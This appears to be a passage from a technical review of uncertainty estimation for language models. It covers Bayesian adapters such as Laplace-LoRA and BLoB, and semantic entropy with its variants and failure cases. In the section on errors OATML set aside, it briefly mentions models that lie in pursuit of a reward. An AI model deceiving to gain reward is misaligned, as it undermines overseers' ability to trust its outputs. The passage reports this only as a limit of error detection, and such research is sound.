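Temperature scaling removed much of the calibration error without any posterior, and did better than Laplace-LoRA on ARC-Challenge. On questions with two options, it shrinks every gap between the two scores by the same factor, so it cannot change which answers the model is more confident about. Much of the miscalibration on Winogrande was therefore general overconfidence that a single number could correct. Laplace-LoRA has the practical advantage of setting λ from the training data alone, which matters when there are only 640 examples. Both papers focus on calibration, so it is less clear how much a posterior improves the ranking of right and wrong answers.

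Wang and colleagues measured a calibration error of 33.3 for Laplace-LoRA on ARC-Easy after 5,000 training steps, while Yang and colleagues had reported 5.4 after the same number. Wang and colleagues used their own implementation, with the same settings on every task except ARC-Challenge, where those settings failed. The higher error may reflect Laplace-LoRA's sensitivity to settings, so the table is weak evidence that BLoB is better in general.

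Both teams also trained models on OpenBookQA, a set of elementary science questions, and tested them on other subjects. Laplace-LoRA reduced the calibration error on law questions from 35.2 to 24.7 and on health questions from 34.2 to 17.9. These are large improvements, but confidence that is still off by about 25 points on average can't safely be used to decide when a lawyer should step in. In tests by Wang and colleagues, BLoB cut the error on college physics from 29.6 to 18.3, which was about level with an ensemble of three adapters (17.5) but worse than Laplace-LoRA (13.9).

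### What it costs and what it leaves out

Training takes little extra memory or time. Yang and colleagues found that Laplace-LoRA added 1–5% to memory use and about 10% to running time, and they expected the added time to fall to around 1% in normal use. BLoB added 3–13% to memory use and about 15% to training time.

Wang and colleagues found that BLoB, with ten samples, took 9 to 11 times as long as an ordinary adapter to answer questions, about the same multiple as OATML reports for its sampling method. Laplace-LoRA took at least 18 times as long, and more than 100 times as long on two tasks. It also used three to five times the memory.

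The six tasks all have fixed answers. Wang and colleagues say that using BLoB to generate text "requires further investigation", so it had not yet solved the problem of measuring uncertainty in free text, which led other groups to semantic entropy. BLoB also applies only to models being fine-tuned.

An adapter posterior also covers only some of the model's possible errors. Every draw shares the same 7 billion frozen weights, so the spread among adapters mostly measures uncertainty about what the model learned from the small fine-tuning dataset. If the model learned a myth about the brain in pretraining and the fine-tuning data never mention it, the draws will probably all repeat the myth.

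Work on this branch has continued. *Training-Free Bayesianization for Low-Rank Adapters of Large Language Models* (2024) proposed a way to turn a trained adapter into a distribution without further training, again with Gaussians on A. *Bayesian Adaptation Gym* (2026) benchmarks Bayesian adapters on models that handle more than text, and still covers Laplace-LoRA.

### Why one model's samples can't separate ignorance from ambiguity

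A distribution over weights offers something that calibration alone does not, which is a way to divide uncertainty by its source. Rearranging the formula for mutual information gives:

H[ p(y | x, D) ] = E_w H[ p(y | x, w) ] + I(y; w | x, D)

Total uncertainty is the sum of the expected entropy (the average entropy of the individual models) and the mutual information. Under certain assumptions, the first approximates aleatoric uncertainty and the second approximates epistemic uncertainty.

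Suppose two models drawn from a posterior are asked whether a treaty dates from 1919 or 1920. The first gives 1919 a probability of 90% and the second gives it 30%. The average probability is 60%, which has an entropy of 0.971 bits. The two models' individual entropies are 0.469 and 0.881 bits, with a mean of 0.675. The remaining 0.296 bits come from the disagreement between the models, which more data about the treaty could remove.

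Now suppose that the treaty was signed in 1919 and took effect in 1920, and the question could refer to either date. Both models have learned both dates and give 1919 a probability of 60%, because people more often mean the signing. The total entropy is again 0.971 bits, but the expected entropy is also 0.971 bits, so the mutual information is zero. More data about the treaty wouldn't reduce this uncertainty, but asking the user which date they meant would.

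Someone with only one model may see 60% in either case. A thousand sampled answers would be enough to estimate that figure to within about three percentage points, but even a million wouldn't show whether another plausible model would have given 90% or 30%.

The decomposition treats disagreement between models as a sign of ignorance, which works only if models that lack knowledge give different answers. If both models had learned the same wrong date, each might give it 99% probability. Both terms would then be close to zero, just as they would if the date were correct.

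### Varying the question instead of the model

Hou, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *Decomposing Uncertainty for Large Language Models through Input Clarification Ensembling*, tried to recover the distinction without a posterior. They kept the model fixed and varied the question. A language model first writes several clarifications of the input. For "Who is the president of this country?", one might specify that the country is the United States, and others might name different countries. The model being tested then answers each clarified version several times, and the method averages the resulting distributions. With c for a clarification, the decomposition becomes:

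H[ p(y | x) ] = I(y; c | x) + E_c H[ p(y | x, c) ]

The two terms of the decomposition have swapped meanings. Disagreement between clarifications now measures aleatoric uncertainty from an ambiguous question, and the uncertainty that remains after clarification is an estimate of the model's epistemic uncertainty. For example, if a question about "the president" could refer to either of two equally likely countries, and the model has no uncertainty about who leads each one, the total uncertainty is one bit and all of it comes from ambiguity.

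Hou and colleagues compared their method with an imitation of an ensemble, in which they gave GPT-3.5 five different sets of worked examples and treated the results as five models. On 200 questions from AmbigQA, a dataset that marks which questions are ambiguous, the imitation gave ambiguous and clear questions the same average aleatoric uncertainty, 0.13. Its AUROC for detecting ambiguity was 0.54, compared with 0.55 for semantic entropy, which measures only total uncertainty, and 0.72 for the new method with clarifications written by GPT-4.

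The result depends heavily on the clarifications. When Hou and colleagues supplied the dataset's own disambiguations, the AUROC rose to 0.90. The ambiguities in AmbigQA are often subtle. For example, the answer to a question about the lowest number on the FM dial depends on the country. A model that lacks this information won't generate clarifications that specify the country, and the method would then count the ambiguity as missing knowledge.

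The method can also misclassify the uncertainty in clear questions that have several right answers, such as a request for a prime number below ten. That question needs no clarification, so the method would attribute all the uncertainty to missing knowledge. Hou and colleagues assume that ambiguous input is the only source of aleatoric uncertainty, and acknowledge that their second term departs from the usual definition of epistemic uncertainty.

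Separating the sources of uncertainty helped much less with finding mistakes. On grade-school mathematics problems, the total uncertainty from clarifications detected wrong answers with an AUROC of 0.90, compared with 0.88 for semantic entropy. The gap was wider on factual questions, at 0.72 to 0.64, but asking the model for its confidence gave 0.70. A better reason to separate the sources is that it helps decide what to do next. If ambiguity is high, the system can offer the user a choice of clarifications, and if the remaining uncertainty is high, it needs more information or a person who knows the answer.

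Other work focused on epistemic uncertainty, which comes from missing knowledge. *Uncertainty Quantification for Hallucination Detection in Large Language Models* (2025) cites a NeurIPS 2024 paper by Abbasi-Yadkori, Kuzborskij, György and Szepesvari on estimating it with iterative prompting.

### The defence of the Bayesian programme and the doubts about it

The fullest defence of the Bayesian approach came from Papamarkou, Skoularidou and colleagues (2024) in *Position: Bayesian Deep Learning is Needed in the Age of Large-Scale AI*. Its 25 authors include Wilson, whose group published its non-Bayesian method for language models the same year, and Laurence Aitchison, the last author on Laplace-LoRA.

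Papamarkou and colleagues repeat the safety rationale almost unchanged, adding that an uncertain system can also postpone a decision until it has more data. As evidence that language models need uncertainty estimates, they show Bing Chat and Llama 2 70B confidently giving wrong answers to a question about OS(=O)(=O)O, a standard way of writing sulphuric acid as text. These models were overconfident, but a Bayesian version might have been too. A posterior would help if plausible models gave different answers about the molecule, and the paper doesn't test whether they do.

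Their argument is stronger for small datasets. A hospital that adapts a model to a few hundred patient records has good reason to ask how far those records determine the result, and Laplace-LoRA's largest gains came in a similar setting. They also argue that Bayesian methods can use existing knowledge through the prior and help choose which examples to label.

Papamarkou and colleagues describe Bayesian approaches to large language models as "relatively unexplored", and say that more meaningful applications are needed to get beyond proof of concept. They call it an open question whether any scalable Bayesian method can outperform deep ensembles. Laplace and variational approximations, the families to which Laplace-LoRA and BLoB belong, cover only one region of good weights. They also concede that if uncertainty estimates take much more compute than ordinary predictions, it may be wiser to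 use that compute for a better model.

At the Dagstuhl seminar that November, participants debated the motion "Bayes is useless if we cannot scale to LLMs". Supporters thought the field had to scale to stay relevant. Opponents pointed to scientific experiments and other problems with little data, and suggested using language models as priors within Bayesian methods. In another debate, some participants argued that large networks have no clearly defined prior and that simpler methods are often more cost-effective. The other side blamed the implementations, not Bayes' theorem, and said Bayesian methods are valuable for fine-tuning on small datasets.

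Aitchison questioned whether pretraining needs a posterior. He argued that standard training is equivalent to Bayesian averaging as long as the model sees each example only once, because it then predicts every example before learning from it and has no chance to overfit. The equivalence does not hold when training repeats examples. Even when it holds, it concerns the quality of the averaged prediction. The developer still ends up with one network, so they can't compare predictions across networks to separate ignorance from ambiguity.

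In their summary of the seminar, Fortuin and colleagues also warned that researchers expected too much of Bayesian methods, overlooked simpler alternatives and then lost faith when the results disappointed. The participants thought the critical benefit unique to Bayesian methods was that a model could be updated with new data without being completely retrained. That conclusion fits poorly with the safety rationale, since Gal and McAllister had valued Bayesian methods mainly for the warnings they could give.

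## How semantic entropy is computed

Semantic entropy does without a distribution over weights and measures how much the meanings of one model's sampled answers vary.

Kuhn and colleagues illustrate the need for it with the question "What is the capital of France?" Suppose a model answers "Paris" with probability 0.5, "It's Paris" with probability 0.4 and "London" with probability 0.1. Entropy over wording counts three different outcomes:

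−0.5 ln 0.5 − 0.4 ln 0.4 − 0.1 ln 0.1 = 0.94

The result would be the same if the second answer were "Rome", although a model torn between Paris and Rome is far less sure of the answer. Merging the two answers that mean Paris leaves probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1:

−0.9 ln 0.9 − 0.1 ln 0.1 = 0.33

These figures use natural logarithms. Multiplying by 1.44 converts them to bits.

### From sampled answers to clusters

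The first step is to sample several answers from the model, changing only the random seed. How much the answers vary depends on the temperature, a number that divides the model's raw scores before softmax. If one token scores a point higher than its only rival, its probability is 88% at temperature 0.5, 73% at 1 and 66% at 1.5. A high temperature produces more of the possible meanings but makes each answer less accurate. Kuhn and colleagues got the best results at 0.5 and found that using more than ten samples helped little.

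OATML's 2024 paper in *Nature* also used ten samples, at temperature 1, and excluded very unlikely tokens. The group drew one more answer at temperature 0.1 to represent the model's best attempt. They marked this answer right or wrong and used the other ten only to measure uncertainty.

The second step is to decide which answers mean the same thing. The method treats two answers as equivalent if each entails the other, meaning that if either is true, the other must be too. Both directions matter because "She was born in Lyon" entails "She was born in France", but not the reverse. The comparison must also include the question, because "Paris" makes no claim on its own but means the same as the full sentence when it answers the question about France.

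Kuhn and colleagues used DeBERTa-large for this, a 1.5-billion-parameter model that other researchers had trained to label pairs of sentences as entailment, contradiction or neutral. They checked its judgements against 300 hand-labelled samples and found it 92.7% accurate on TriviaQA, which consists of trivia questions, and 95.5% accurate on CoQA, which asks questions about a passage. When answers were sampled at temperature 1.5, its accuracy fell to 61% because many of them were nonsensical combinations of words from the passage. In 2024 OATML mostly used GPT-3.5 instead, prompting it with the question and both answers, and found that it agreed well with human raters.

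Even with 92.7% accuracy per comparison, errors can accumulate because one question needs several comparisons. If errors were independent, nine comparisons would all be right only about half the time. Real errors are probably concentrated in a few hard cases, so the chance of getting every comparison right should be higher for most questions.

The clustering algorithm starts a cluster with the first answer. It compares each later answer with the first member of each existing cluster, adds it to a cluster if the two answers entail each other, and starts a new cluster if it finds no match. Ten answers require nine comparisons if they all have the same meaning, and 45, one for every pair, if all their meanings differ.

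Checking only one member of each cluster is safe if equivalence is transitive, so that if A matches B and B matches C, then A matches C. Kuhn and colleagues acknowledge that a fallible classifier doesn't guarantee this, so the clusters can depend on the order of the answers. Suppose the classifier matches "the central nervous system" with both "the brain" and "the spinal cord", but doesn't match those two with each other. If "the central nervous system" comes first, all three answers land in one cluster. If "the brain" comes first, "the spinal cord" gets its own cluster. Kuhn and colleagues inspected their outputs and noticed no problem of this kind.

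### The formulas and length normalization

The last step adds up probabilities within each cluster and takes the entropy. For a question x, an answer s made of tokens s_1, s_2 and so on, and a meaning c:

p(s | x) = Π_i p(s_i | s_1 … s_{i−1}, x)

p(c | x) = Σ_{s ∈ c} p(s | x)

SE(x) = −Σ_c p(c | x) ln p(c | x)

The product in the first line gets smaller as an answer gets longer. If a model gives every token a probability of 90%, an answer of ten tokens has a probability of 35% and one of thirty tokens has 4%. Longer answers therefore add more to the entropy even when their individual tokens are just as probable. Length normalization replaces the product with the geometric mean of the token probabilities, which is 90% in both cases.

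Kuhn and colleagues interpret length normalization as assuming that uncertainty doesn't depend on sentence length. That is sometimes roughly true, but on a trivia question whose expected answer is a word or two, a long reply may well be more uncertain. In their experiments, normalization had a large effect on CoQA and none on TriviaQA. Both Oxford papers say the practice has "little theoretical justification" and rely on its record in experiments, which is mixed. Ciosek, Felicioni and Ghiassian, at Spotify, compared estimates with and without normalization in *Hallucination Detection on a Budget* (2025) and found it difficult to say which were better.

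### Three estimators

Nobody can list every answer a model might give, so the entropy has to be estimated from the sample. With K clusters, the 2023 paper gives this estimator:

SE(x) ≈ −(1/K) Σ_i ln p(C_i | x)

For the Paris example, the estimator returns 1.20, nearly four times the true value, because it gives London as much weight as Paris. Kuhn and colleagues describe the estimator as unbiased, but the formula averages over distinct meanings, which makes it biased. An average over sampled answers would be unbiased if the cluster probabilities were known exactly. In the example, about nine in ten samples would mean Paris, and the average would come to about 0.33.

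In 2024 the group weighted each cluster by its probability instead, after rescaling the probabilities to add up to one:

SE(x) ≈ −Σ_i P_i ln P_i, with P_i = p(C_i | x) / Σ_j p(C_j | x)

The rescaling is necessary because length-normalized values are no longer true probabilities. Three wordings of one answer might have values of 0.8, 0.7 and 0.6, which add up to 2.1. If a fourth answer with a different meaning has 0.3, rescaling gives the two clusters 0.875 and 0.125, and the entropy is 0.38.

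OATML reports that the new estimator worked much better, although it says both estimators should have the same expected value. The group also changed the models, lengthened the answers, and fixed tokenizer bugs that had made the 2023 results much worse. Comparing the two papers' scores therefore can't isolate the effect of the estimator.

The discrete version ignores token probabilities and uses the share of answers in each cluster. Suppose ten answers give the birth year of an obscure botanist. Six say 1871 in various wordings, three say 1884 and one says 1902:

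−0.6 ln 0.6 − 0.3 ln 0.3 − 0.1 ln 0.1 = 0.90

If all ten had the same meaning, the result would be zero, and if all ten had different meanings, it would be ln 10, or 2.30. Counting wordings instead of meanings could also give 2.30 here, if no two sentences were identical. OATML found that the discrete version performed about as well as the version that uses token probabilities.

| Estimator | Formula | Needs token probabilities | Result for Paris 0.9, London 0.1 |
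|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | −(1/K) Σ ln p(C_i) | Yes | 1.20 |
| 2024, normalized | −Σ P_i ln P_i | Yes | 0.33 |
| 2024, discrete | −Σ (n_i/M) ln (n_i/M), for n_i of M answers | No | 0.33 if nine of ten answers mean Paris |

None of these numbers is the probability that an answer is wrong. Kuhn and colleagues explain that checking calibration would require the total probability of every possible wording of the correct answer, which nobody can compute for free text. They therefore evaluate the method by AUROC. Anyone who uses the method has to choose the entropy above which an answer counts as too uncertain.

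### Where clustering breaks

In one of OATML's own examples, semantic entropy raises a false alarm. Asked when the broadcaster BSkyB launched its digital service, Llama 2 70B sometimes answered "1998" and sometimes "1 October 1998". The algorithm put these answers in separate clusters because the full date entails the year but not the reverse, and it flagged the answer as a likely confabulation. The reference answer was 1998, which is consistent with both. Entropy over wording, usually the worse measure, correctly did not flag the answer.

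Grouping answers that differ in meaning hides real disagreement. OATML found a case where the system treated "brain" and "central nervous system" as equivalent answers to a question about which part of the body encephalitis inflames. The two terms would be close enough in many conversations, but only "brain" is correct here.

A stricter test of equivalence would produce more false alarms like the BSkyB one, and a looser test would hide more errors like the one about encephalitis. How strict the test should be depends on the question, since someone writing a history of British television may care about the exact day. OATML recommends checking real examples from the intended use before relying on the method. It also found that judging whether two answers match is generally easier for models than answering the original question, so a fairly small model can do the clustering.

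### Paragraphs and longer text

A paragraph contains many claims, and two versions of it may agree on some and differ on others. Resampling it sentence by sentence doesn't solve this. In a biography, the next sentence might be about the person's family in one sample and their profession in another, but that difference is little evidence of whether the model knows either fact.

OATML therefore works claim by claim. A language model first splits the paragraph into factual claims. For each claim, it writes six questions that the claim might answer, without revealing the fact. The original model answers each question three times, with the text up to that point as context. The method computes the discrete semantic entropy of the three new answers together with the original claim, then averages this entropy over the six questions.

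For example, a claim might be that a chemist's first job was in Leeds. If the three new answers to "Where did she first work?" are Leeds, Leeds and York, then three of the four items (the original claim and the new answers) agree, and the entropy is 0.56. If another question gets four different answers, its entropy is 1.39. If there is complete agreement on each of the other four questions, the average entropy across all six is 0.32.

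The group tried this on biographies that GPT-4 wrote of 21 people who had Wikipedia pages but little other coverage online. The researchers marked 45 of the biographies' 150 claims as false. They always agreed with the automatic split into claims. Writing the questions was harder, and they call it the main source of errors. The questions sometimes missed an obvious part of the claim. If all the questions about the chemist asked which country she worked in, for example, the answers could agree perfectly even if the model had invented the detail about Leeds. The researchers therefore ran the prompt twice, for three questions each time.

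GPT-4 also often declined to answer, so the method assigns the maximum uncertainty to a question when more than half its answers contain phrases such as "unknown" or "not available". Without such a rule, several refusals could form one cluster and be mistaken for a confident answer.

For these short answers, OATML went back to DeBERTa and used a looser test, in which two answers match if at least one entails the other and neither contradicts the other. Under this rule, "1998" and "1 October 1998" should match.

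### What the method costs

OATML estimates that semantic entropy takes ten times the compute of a plain answer, including both the extra samples and the comparisons between them. The group says about five samples are plenty in practice. Kuhn and colleagues found that ten answers usually fell into a few clusters, which keeps the number of comparisons low. In their setup, comparing a pair with DeBERTa was also much faster than generating one token with the main model, which had up to 30 billion parameters.

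Longer text requires more sampling. Each claim is checked with six questions and three answers to each, which makes 18 extra answers per claim. A one-paragraph biography has about seven claims, so checking it takes nearly 130 short answers, in addition to writing the questions. One way to avoid repeated sampling is to train a probe that predicts semantic entropy from the model's activations.

### Kernel language entropy: degrees of similarity

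Clustering treats two answers as either the same or different. Nikitin, Kossen and colleagues (2024) point out in *Kernel Language Entropy* that "apple" then differs from "granny smith" exactly as much as from "house". Their method, which Gal and Kossen of OATML helped to develop, replaces the clusters with a table of graded similarities between answers.

An entailment model scores every pair of answers in both directions, and those scores become the weights of the links in a network of answers. The method then converts the links into similarities, for instance with a heat kernel:

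K = exp(−tL)

L is the Laplacian, a matrix that records how strongly each answer is linked to the others. The formula describes how heat applied to one answer would spread to the rest over a time t, so closely linked answers get high similarity. If t is too large, the heat spreads evenly, which makes all linked answers look alike and drives the entropy towards zero. To avoid this, Nikitin and colleagues either tune t on held-out questions or use simulated networks to rule out values that cause it.

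After rescaling K so that its diagonal adds up to one, the method computes its von Neumann entropy, a measure from quantum physics:

KLE(x) = −Tr[K ln K] = −Σ_i λ_i ln λ_i

The λ_i are the eigenvalues of K, which take the place of the cluster probabilities. For two answers with similarity r, they are (1 + r)/2 and (1 − r)/2. The entropy falls from 0.69 for unrelated answers (r = 0), the same as for two equal clusters, to zero for equivalent answers (r = 1). If the two BSkyB dates had a similarity of 0.8, the entropy would be 0.33, compared with 0.69 if they were in separate clusters.

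Ordinary semantic entropy is a special case of the measure that Nikitin and colleagues propose. If answers in the same cluster are fully similar and answers in different clusters have nothing in common, each cluster contributes one non-zero eigenvalue, equal to its probability, and the two measures agree. The extra arithmetic takes very little time compared with running the language model, and the method needs no token probabilities. Nikitin and colleagues report better error detection than earlier methods across models with up to 70 billion parameters.

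Similarity can mislead when a small difference in wording changes the meaning. In OATML's research, a model asked for the target of the cancer drug sotorasib sometimes answered KRAS G12C, which is correct, and sometimes KRAS G12D. These answers differ by only one letter, but an entailment model that recognises the contradiction would give them a low similarity. If it responded to the shared wording instead, it would lower the uncertainty estimate for the kind of error that semantic entropy is meant to catch.

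### A Bayesian estimator for small samples

Ciosek and colleagues kept the definition of semantic entropy but tried to estimate it from fewer answers. With only two answers, the discrete version is 0 if they mean the same thing and 0.69 if they don't. Two matching answers are weak evidence that a third would match, so a score of zero understates the uncertainty.

Their solution is Bayesian, but the distribution is over the probabilities of the possible meanings, and the model's weights stay fixed. If the model could express K meanings and c_j of the N samples have meaning j, the belief about those probabilities is a Dirichlet distribution with parameters α + c_1 to α + c_K. The constant α sets the strength of the prior. The expected entropy has an exact formula:

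E[h] = ψ(1 + Kα + N) − Σ_j [(α + c_j) / (Kα + N)] ψ(1 + α + c_j)

Here ψ is the digamma function, which is close to the natural logarithm for large numbers. With two possible meanings and α = 1, two matching answers give an expected entropy of 0.46, and ten matching answers lower it to 0.25. The discrete version gives zero in both cases.

Token probabilities narrow the estimate further, because the probability of a meaning must be at least the total probability of the different wordings already sampled for it. If a single sampled answer has a probability of 95%, its meaning has at least 95%, and if there is only one other possible meaning, the entropy can't exceed 0.20. The estimator can therefore be useful after only one sample. The exact formula no longer applies under this constraint, so the method computes the average numerically, which takes negligible compute compared with generating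 another answer.

In practice, nobody knows how many meanings are possible, so Ciosek and colleagues estimated the likely range from 200 training questions per dataset. The estimate requires no labels for right and wrong answers, but a range learned from trivia may not suit other kinds of questions.

The method can also vary the number of samples by question, drawing more answers until the variance of the entropy estimate is low enough. In experiments by Ciosek and colleagues, it needed 59% as many samples as the earlier estimators to reach the same AUROC. The advantage was largest with very few samples. For Llama 2 on TriviaQA, the AUROC was 0.74 with two samples and 0.76 with five, compared with 0.67 and 0.73 for the discrete version.

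### Semantic Energy: when every answer agrees

A better estimate of semantic entropy helps little when the model repeats the same wrong answer. In *Semantic Energy*, Ma, Pan and colleagues (2025) looked at questions where every sampled answer fell into one cluster, so the entropy was zero. With Alibaba's Qwen3-8B, about 44% of these unanimous answers to a set of Chinese factual questions were wrong. With a larger model from Baidu, about 14% were wrong on TriviaQA.

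Their method keeps the clusters but replaces probabilities with logits, the raw scores that softmax receives. As with the dog-breed classifier, softmax keeps only the differences between scores and discards their overall level. Ma and colleagues argue that this level carries information, because models tend to produce higher logits on inputs that resemble their training data. For n sampled answers, where answer i has T_i tokens and z is the logit of each chosen token, the uncertainty of a cluster C is:

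U(C) = −(1/n) Σ_{i ∈ C} (1/T_i) Σ_t z(s_t)

Lower energy means more confidence. Suppose a model answers two questions five times each, and all five answers to each question agree, with an average logit of 20 for the first question and 12 for the second. Both questions have a semantic entropy of zero, but their energies are −20 and −12, so the second answer is more doubtful.

On questions where all the sampled answers have the same meaning, semantic entropy has an AUROC of 0.50 because every score is the same. Semantic Energy reached between 0.59 and 0.67 on these questions, depending on the model and dataset. That is better than chance but too weak to rely on alone, and Semantic Energy requires access to the logits, which rules out many commercial models.

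Ma and colleagues also claim that semantic entropy measures only aleatoric uncertainty. This claim is too strong, because semantic entropy rises when a model gives a different birth year each time it is asked, and such a model usually doesn't know the answer.

The theoretical basis for using logits is also weak. Adding ten to every logit would lower every energy by ten without changing any probability, so the usual training objective does not constrain the absolute level of the energy. Ma and colleagues acknowledge a version of this problem. They attribute the useful signal to side effects of how developers initialize and regularize networks, and suggest that a reliable signal may require changing the training objective.

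## How well semantic entropy finds errors, and which errors it misses

OATML ran its main test of semantic entropy on six chat models from the Llama 2, Falcon and Mistral families, with 7 to 70 billion parameters. These models are now several generations old. Each model answered 400 questions from each of five datasets, for 30 combinations of model and dataset. The questions covered trivia (TriviaQA), facts from Wikipedia (SQuAD), life sciences (BioASQ), real Google searches (NQ-Open) and school arithmetic (SVAMP).

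The models had to answer in one sentence, from memory. SQuAD normally supplies a passage containing the answer, but OATML left such passages out because models given them made too few mistakes to study.

### The 2024 results

Averaged over the 30 combinations, semantic entropy had an AUROC of 0.790, so it ranked a wrong answer as more doubtful than a right one 79% of the time. Naive entropy, which measures the spread over wordings, scored 0.691. P(True), in which the model judges a proposed answer, scored 0.698, even though its prompt included up to 20 examples with the correct verdicts. A classifier trained on the model's activations scored 0.687. Semantic entropy stayed between 0.78 and 0.81 across model families and sizes, while P(True) seemed to improve with size. OATML thought P(True) might become more competitive in very capable, honest models.

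A life-science question shows the kind of error the method catches. The question was what the protein STARD10 does, and Llama 2 70B's first answer was that it regulates the mTOR pathway. Other samples described roles in cell movement, the division of reproductive cells and the breakdown of fats in the liver. The reference answer is that it transports lipids. Each sample sounded authoritative, and only comparing them showed that the answers were guesses.

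OATML also measured how much accuracy improves when a system declines the questions with the highest entropy. Suppose a model gets 60 of 100 questions right. If it declines the 20 most uncertain, 16 of which it would have got wrong, it gets 56 of the remaining 80 right, and its accuracy rises from 60% to 70%. OATML averaged this accuracy over every possible cut-off, and semantic entropy had the best average here too.

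The classifier's score fell further when OATML trained it on one dataset and tested it on another, much as Ovadia and colleagues had found with image classifiers. Semantic entropy isn't trained on labelled examples, so it can't depend on patterns in them. This is an advantage for new subjects, although all five datasets consist of short factual or arithmetic questions.

On the GPT-4 biographies, discrete semantic entropy had a higher AUROC than both a version of P(True) and asking GPT-4 whether a claim was likely to be true. It also gave higher accuracy when the system rejected less than 20% of the claims, but P(True) was slightly ahead beyond that point. The experiment shows that the method can work on paragraphs, but 150 claims about 21 people give only a rough idea of how well.

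### The errors OATML set aside

OATML limited its claims to confabulations. The group wrote in its paper that the method does not guarantee factual answers, because it doesn't help when a model's outputs are systematically bad. Its examples were models that have learned a common misconception from their training data, reason or generalize badly in a consistent way, or lie in pursuit of a reward. The group thought these problems have different causes despite similar symptoms, and need separate solutions.

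The paper still presents confabulation detection as a contribution to safety, describing it as progress on part of scalable oversight, the problem of supervising AI systems whose work people can't easily check. It also suggests varying the question as well as the random seed, which might catch some stable errors. A model that always gives the same answer to one wording might contradict itself when the question is rephrased.

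In the 2024 results, every wrong answer counts as an error, including the stable ones that semantic entropy is not meant to catch. OATML therefore called the results a lower bound on how well it detects confabulations. The group also inferred that confabulations were a principal category of error, because the activation classifier did worse than semantic entropy even though it could in principle detect other kinds of error as well. This is weak evidence, because the classifier may have been a poor one. It was trained on 400 examples per dataset and used only final-layer activations.

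### When all the samples agree

Semantic entropy misses a wrong answer when all the sampled answers fall into a single cluster, because the entropy is then zero. In *From Tokens to Semantics*, Pawar, Ramanayake and colleagues (2026) at the American bank BNY measured how often this happens. They tested GPT-4.1-mini, GPT-5.1, GPT-5.4 and Llama 3.3 70B on seven datasets, drawing ten answers per question at temperature 1 for most datasets. Among the questions answered wrongly, the share with zero entropy ranged from 39% on AmbigQA, a dataset of ambiguous questions, to 99% on a set of financial summaries.

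These shares put a ceiling on the method's AUROC. Zero is the lowest possible entropy, so a wrong answer with zero entropy can at best tie with a right answer, and a tie counts as half. If s is the share of wrong answers with zero entropy, then:

AUROC ≤ 1 − s/2

When 39% of the errors have zero semantic entropy, the AUROC can't exceed 0.81, and when 99% do, it can't exceed 0.51.

The same formula supports OATML's claim about confabulations better than the comparison with the classifier does. An average AUROC of 0.790 is possible only if, on average, the samples disagreed for at least 58% of the wrong answers in the 2024 experiment, giving those answers nonzero entropy. Some of that disagreement will have been spurious, as in the BSkyB example, where the algorithm treated "1998" and "1 October 1998" as different answers.

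The 99% figure calls for more caution. Pawar and colleagues had a language model write fictional financial reports with traps in them, such as companies with similar names and figures that differ by a few tenths of a percentage point, so the dataset provides little evidence of how often such errors occur in ordinary use. The models then summarized each report, and the method compared whole summaries with one another, although OATML had warned that longer text has to be split into separate claims first.

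Pawar and colleagues also clustered answers differently from OATML. They converted each answer into an embedding, a list of numbers that mostly reflects what the text is about, and put two answers in the same cluster if their embeddings were similar enough. Two summaries that differ only in which bank lost $14.2 million would have very similar embeddings, while a good entailment model should detect the contradiction. Some clusters may therefore have contained summaries that contradicted each other.

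The GPT-5.4 results are consistent with this. The table compares standard semantic entropy with von Neumann entropy, which uses graded similarities instead of clusters, and with TopK, a score that Pawar and colleagues built from token probabilities.

| Dataset | Task | Semantic entropy | Von Neumann entropy | TopK |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AA Omni Finance | Finance and law questions from memory | 0.51 | 0.54 | 0.72 |
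| AmbigQA | Ambiguous questions from memory | 0.62 | 0.63 | 0.63 |
| HotpotQA | Combining facts from several passages | 0.62 | 0.67 | 0.71 |
| SQuAD | Finding an answer in a passage | 0.48 | 0.55 | 0.75 |
| Long-Text QA | Five-part questions on long documents | 0.62 | 0.62 | 0.69 |
| Financial Summaries | Summarizing reports with traps | 0.49 | 0.75 | 0.56 |
| Cheque Generation | Reading amounts on handwritten cheques | 0.50 | 0.77 | 0.81 |

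On the summaries and the cheques, clustering removed nearly all the information that graded similarity kept, but the improvement from graded similarity was not reliable. With GPT-4.1-mini, von Neumann entropy scored only 0.47 on the summaries and 0.58 on the cheques.

TopK adds the average entropy over the most likely tokens at each position to a measure of how much the model's average token probability varies between samples. The interface for GPT-5.4 returned only one candidate token per position, so the entropy was zero and the scores in the last column come entirely from the variation between samples. This variation is a warning even when the answers agree. For example, all ten answers might give the date 15 December 2021, but with a high probability for the year in some samples and a much lower one in others.

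Even so, TopK misses many of these errors. Among the questions where all samples agreed, 21% to 56% of the wrong answers, depending on the dataset, looked more certain than the typical right answer. An uninformative score would give 50%. Both signals fail when a model makes the same mistake in every sample with high token probabilities.

Raising the temperature does not reliably expose these errors either. On HotpotQA, a higher temperature reduced the share of questions with a single cluster from 89% to 79%, and the team's combined classifiers, which use both clusters and token probabilities, improved. On AmbigQA, the same classifiers did best at a temperature of 0.5 and fell below chance at 1.2.

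These figures are imprecise because each dataset had 200 questions or fewer, and Long-Text QA had only 30. On every dataset, the best method's confidence interval overlapped with at least one other method's. The overall pattern is clearer, since scores based on meaning or similarity alone led in only one of 26 pairings of model and dataset.

### Misconceptions and *The Confidence Manifold*

An error that a model repeats may still be detectable inside the model. *The Confidence Manifold* (Cho, Wu and colleagues, 2026) tested this using TruthfulQA, whose questions invite common misconceptions, on 11 models ranging from GPT-2 (124 million parameters) to Qwen2.5-14B.

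TruthfulQA comes with correct and incorrect answers to each question. Cho and colleagues fed these to a model and recorded its activations at the last token of each answer. They searched for the few directions in which the activations varied most closely with whether the answer was correct. Two to eight directions were enough, and adding more made the results worse.

Within this small space, the average position of the correct answers (μ_c) and the average position of the incorrect ones (μ_i) are all that the method needs. A new answer with position x gets a confidence that depends on its distance from each:

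conf(x) = exp(−‖x − μ_c‖) / [ exp(−‖x − μ_c‖) + exp(−‖x − μ_i‖) ]

If an answer lies 1 unit from the average of the correct answers and 3 units from the average of the incorrect ones, its confidence is 88%. This rule came within 0.02 AUROC of a trained probe. On GPT-2, 25 labelled examples gave an AUROC of 0.69, about 90% of what the full dataset gave.

Semantic entropy did much worse than probes on the same dataset, with an AUROC of 0.58 compared with 0.77–0.92. With five samples per question at temperature 0.7, the average entropy was 0.115 for incorrect answers and 0.060 for correct ones. This difference is in the right direction but was too small to separate them well. In a comparison on four models, semantic entropy scored between 0.55 and 0.60, and trained probes scored between 0.80 and 0.94. Probes trained to predict entropy instead of correctness also failed to separate right answers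 from wrong ones.

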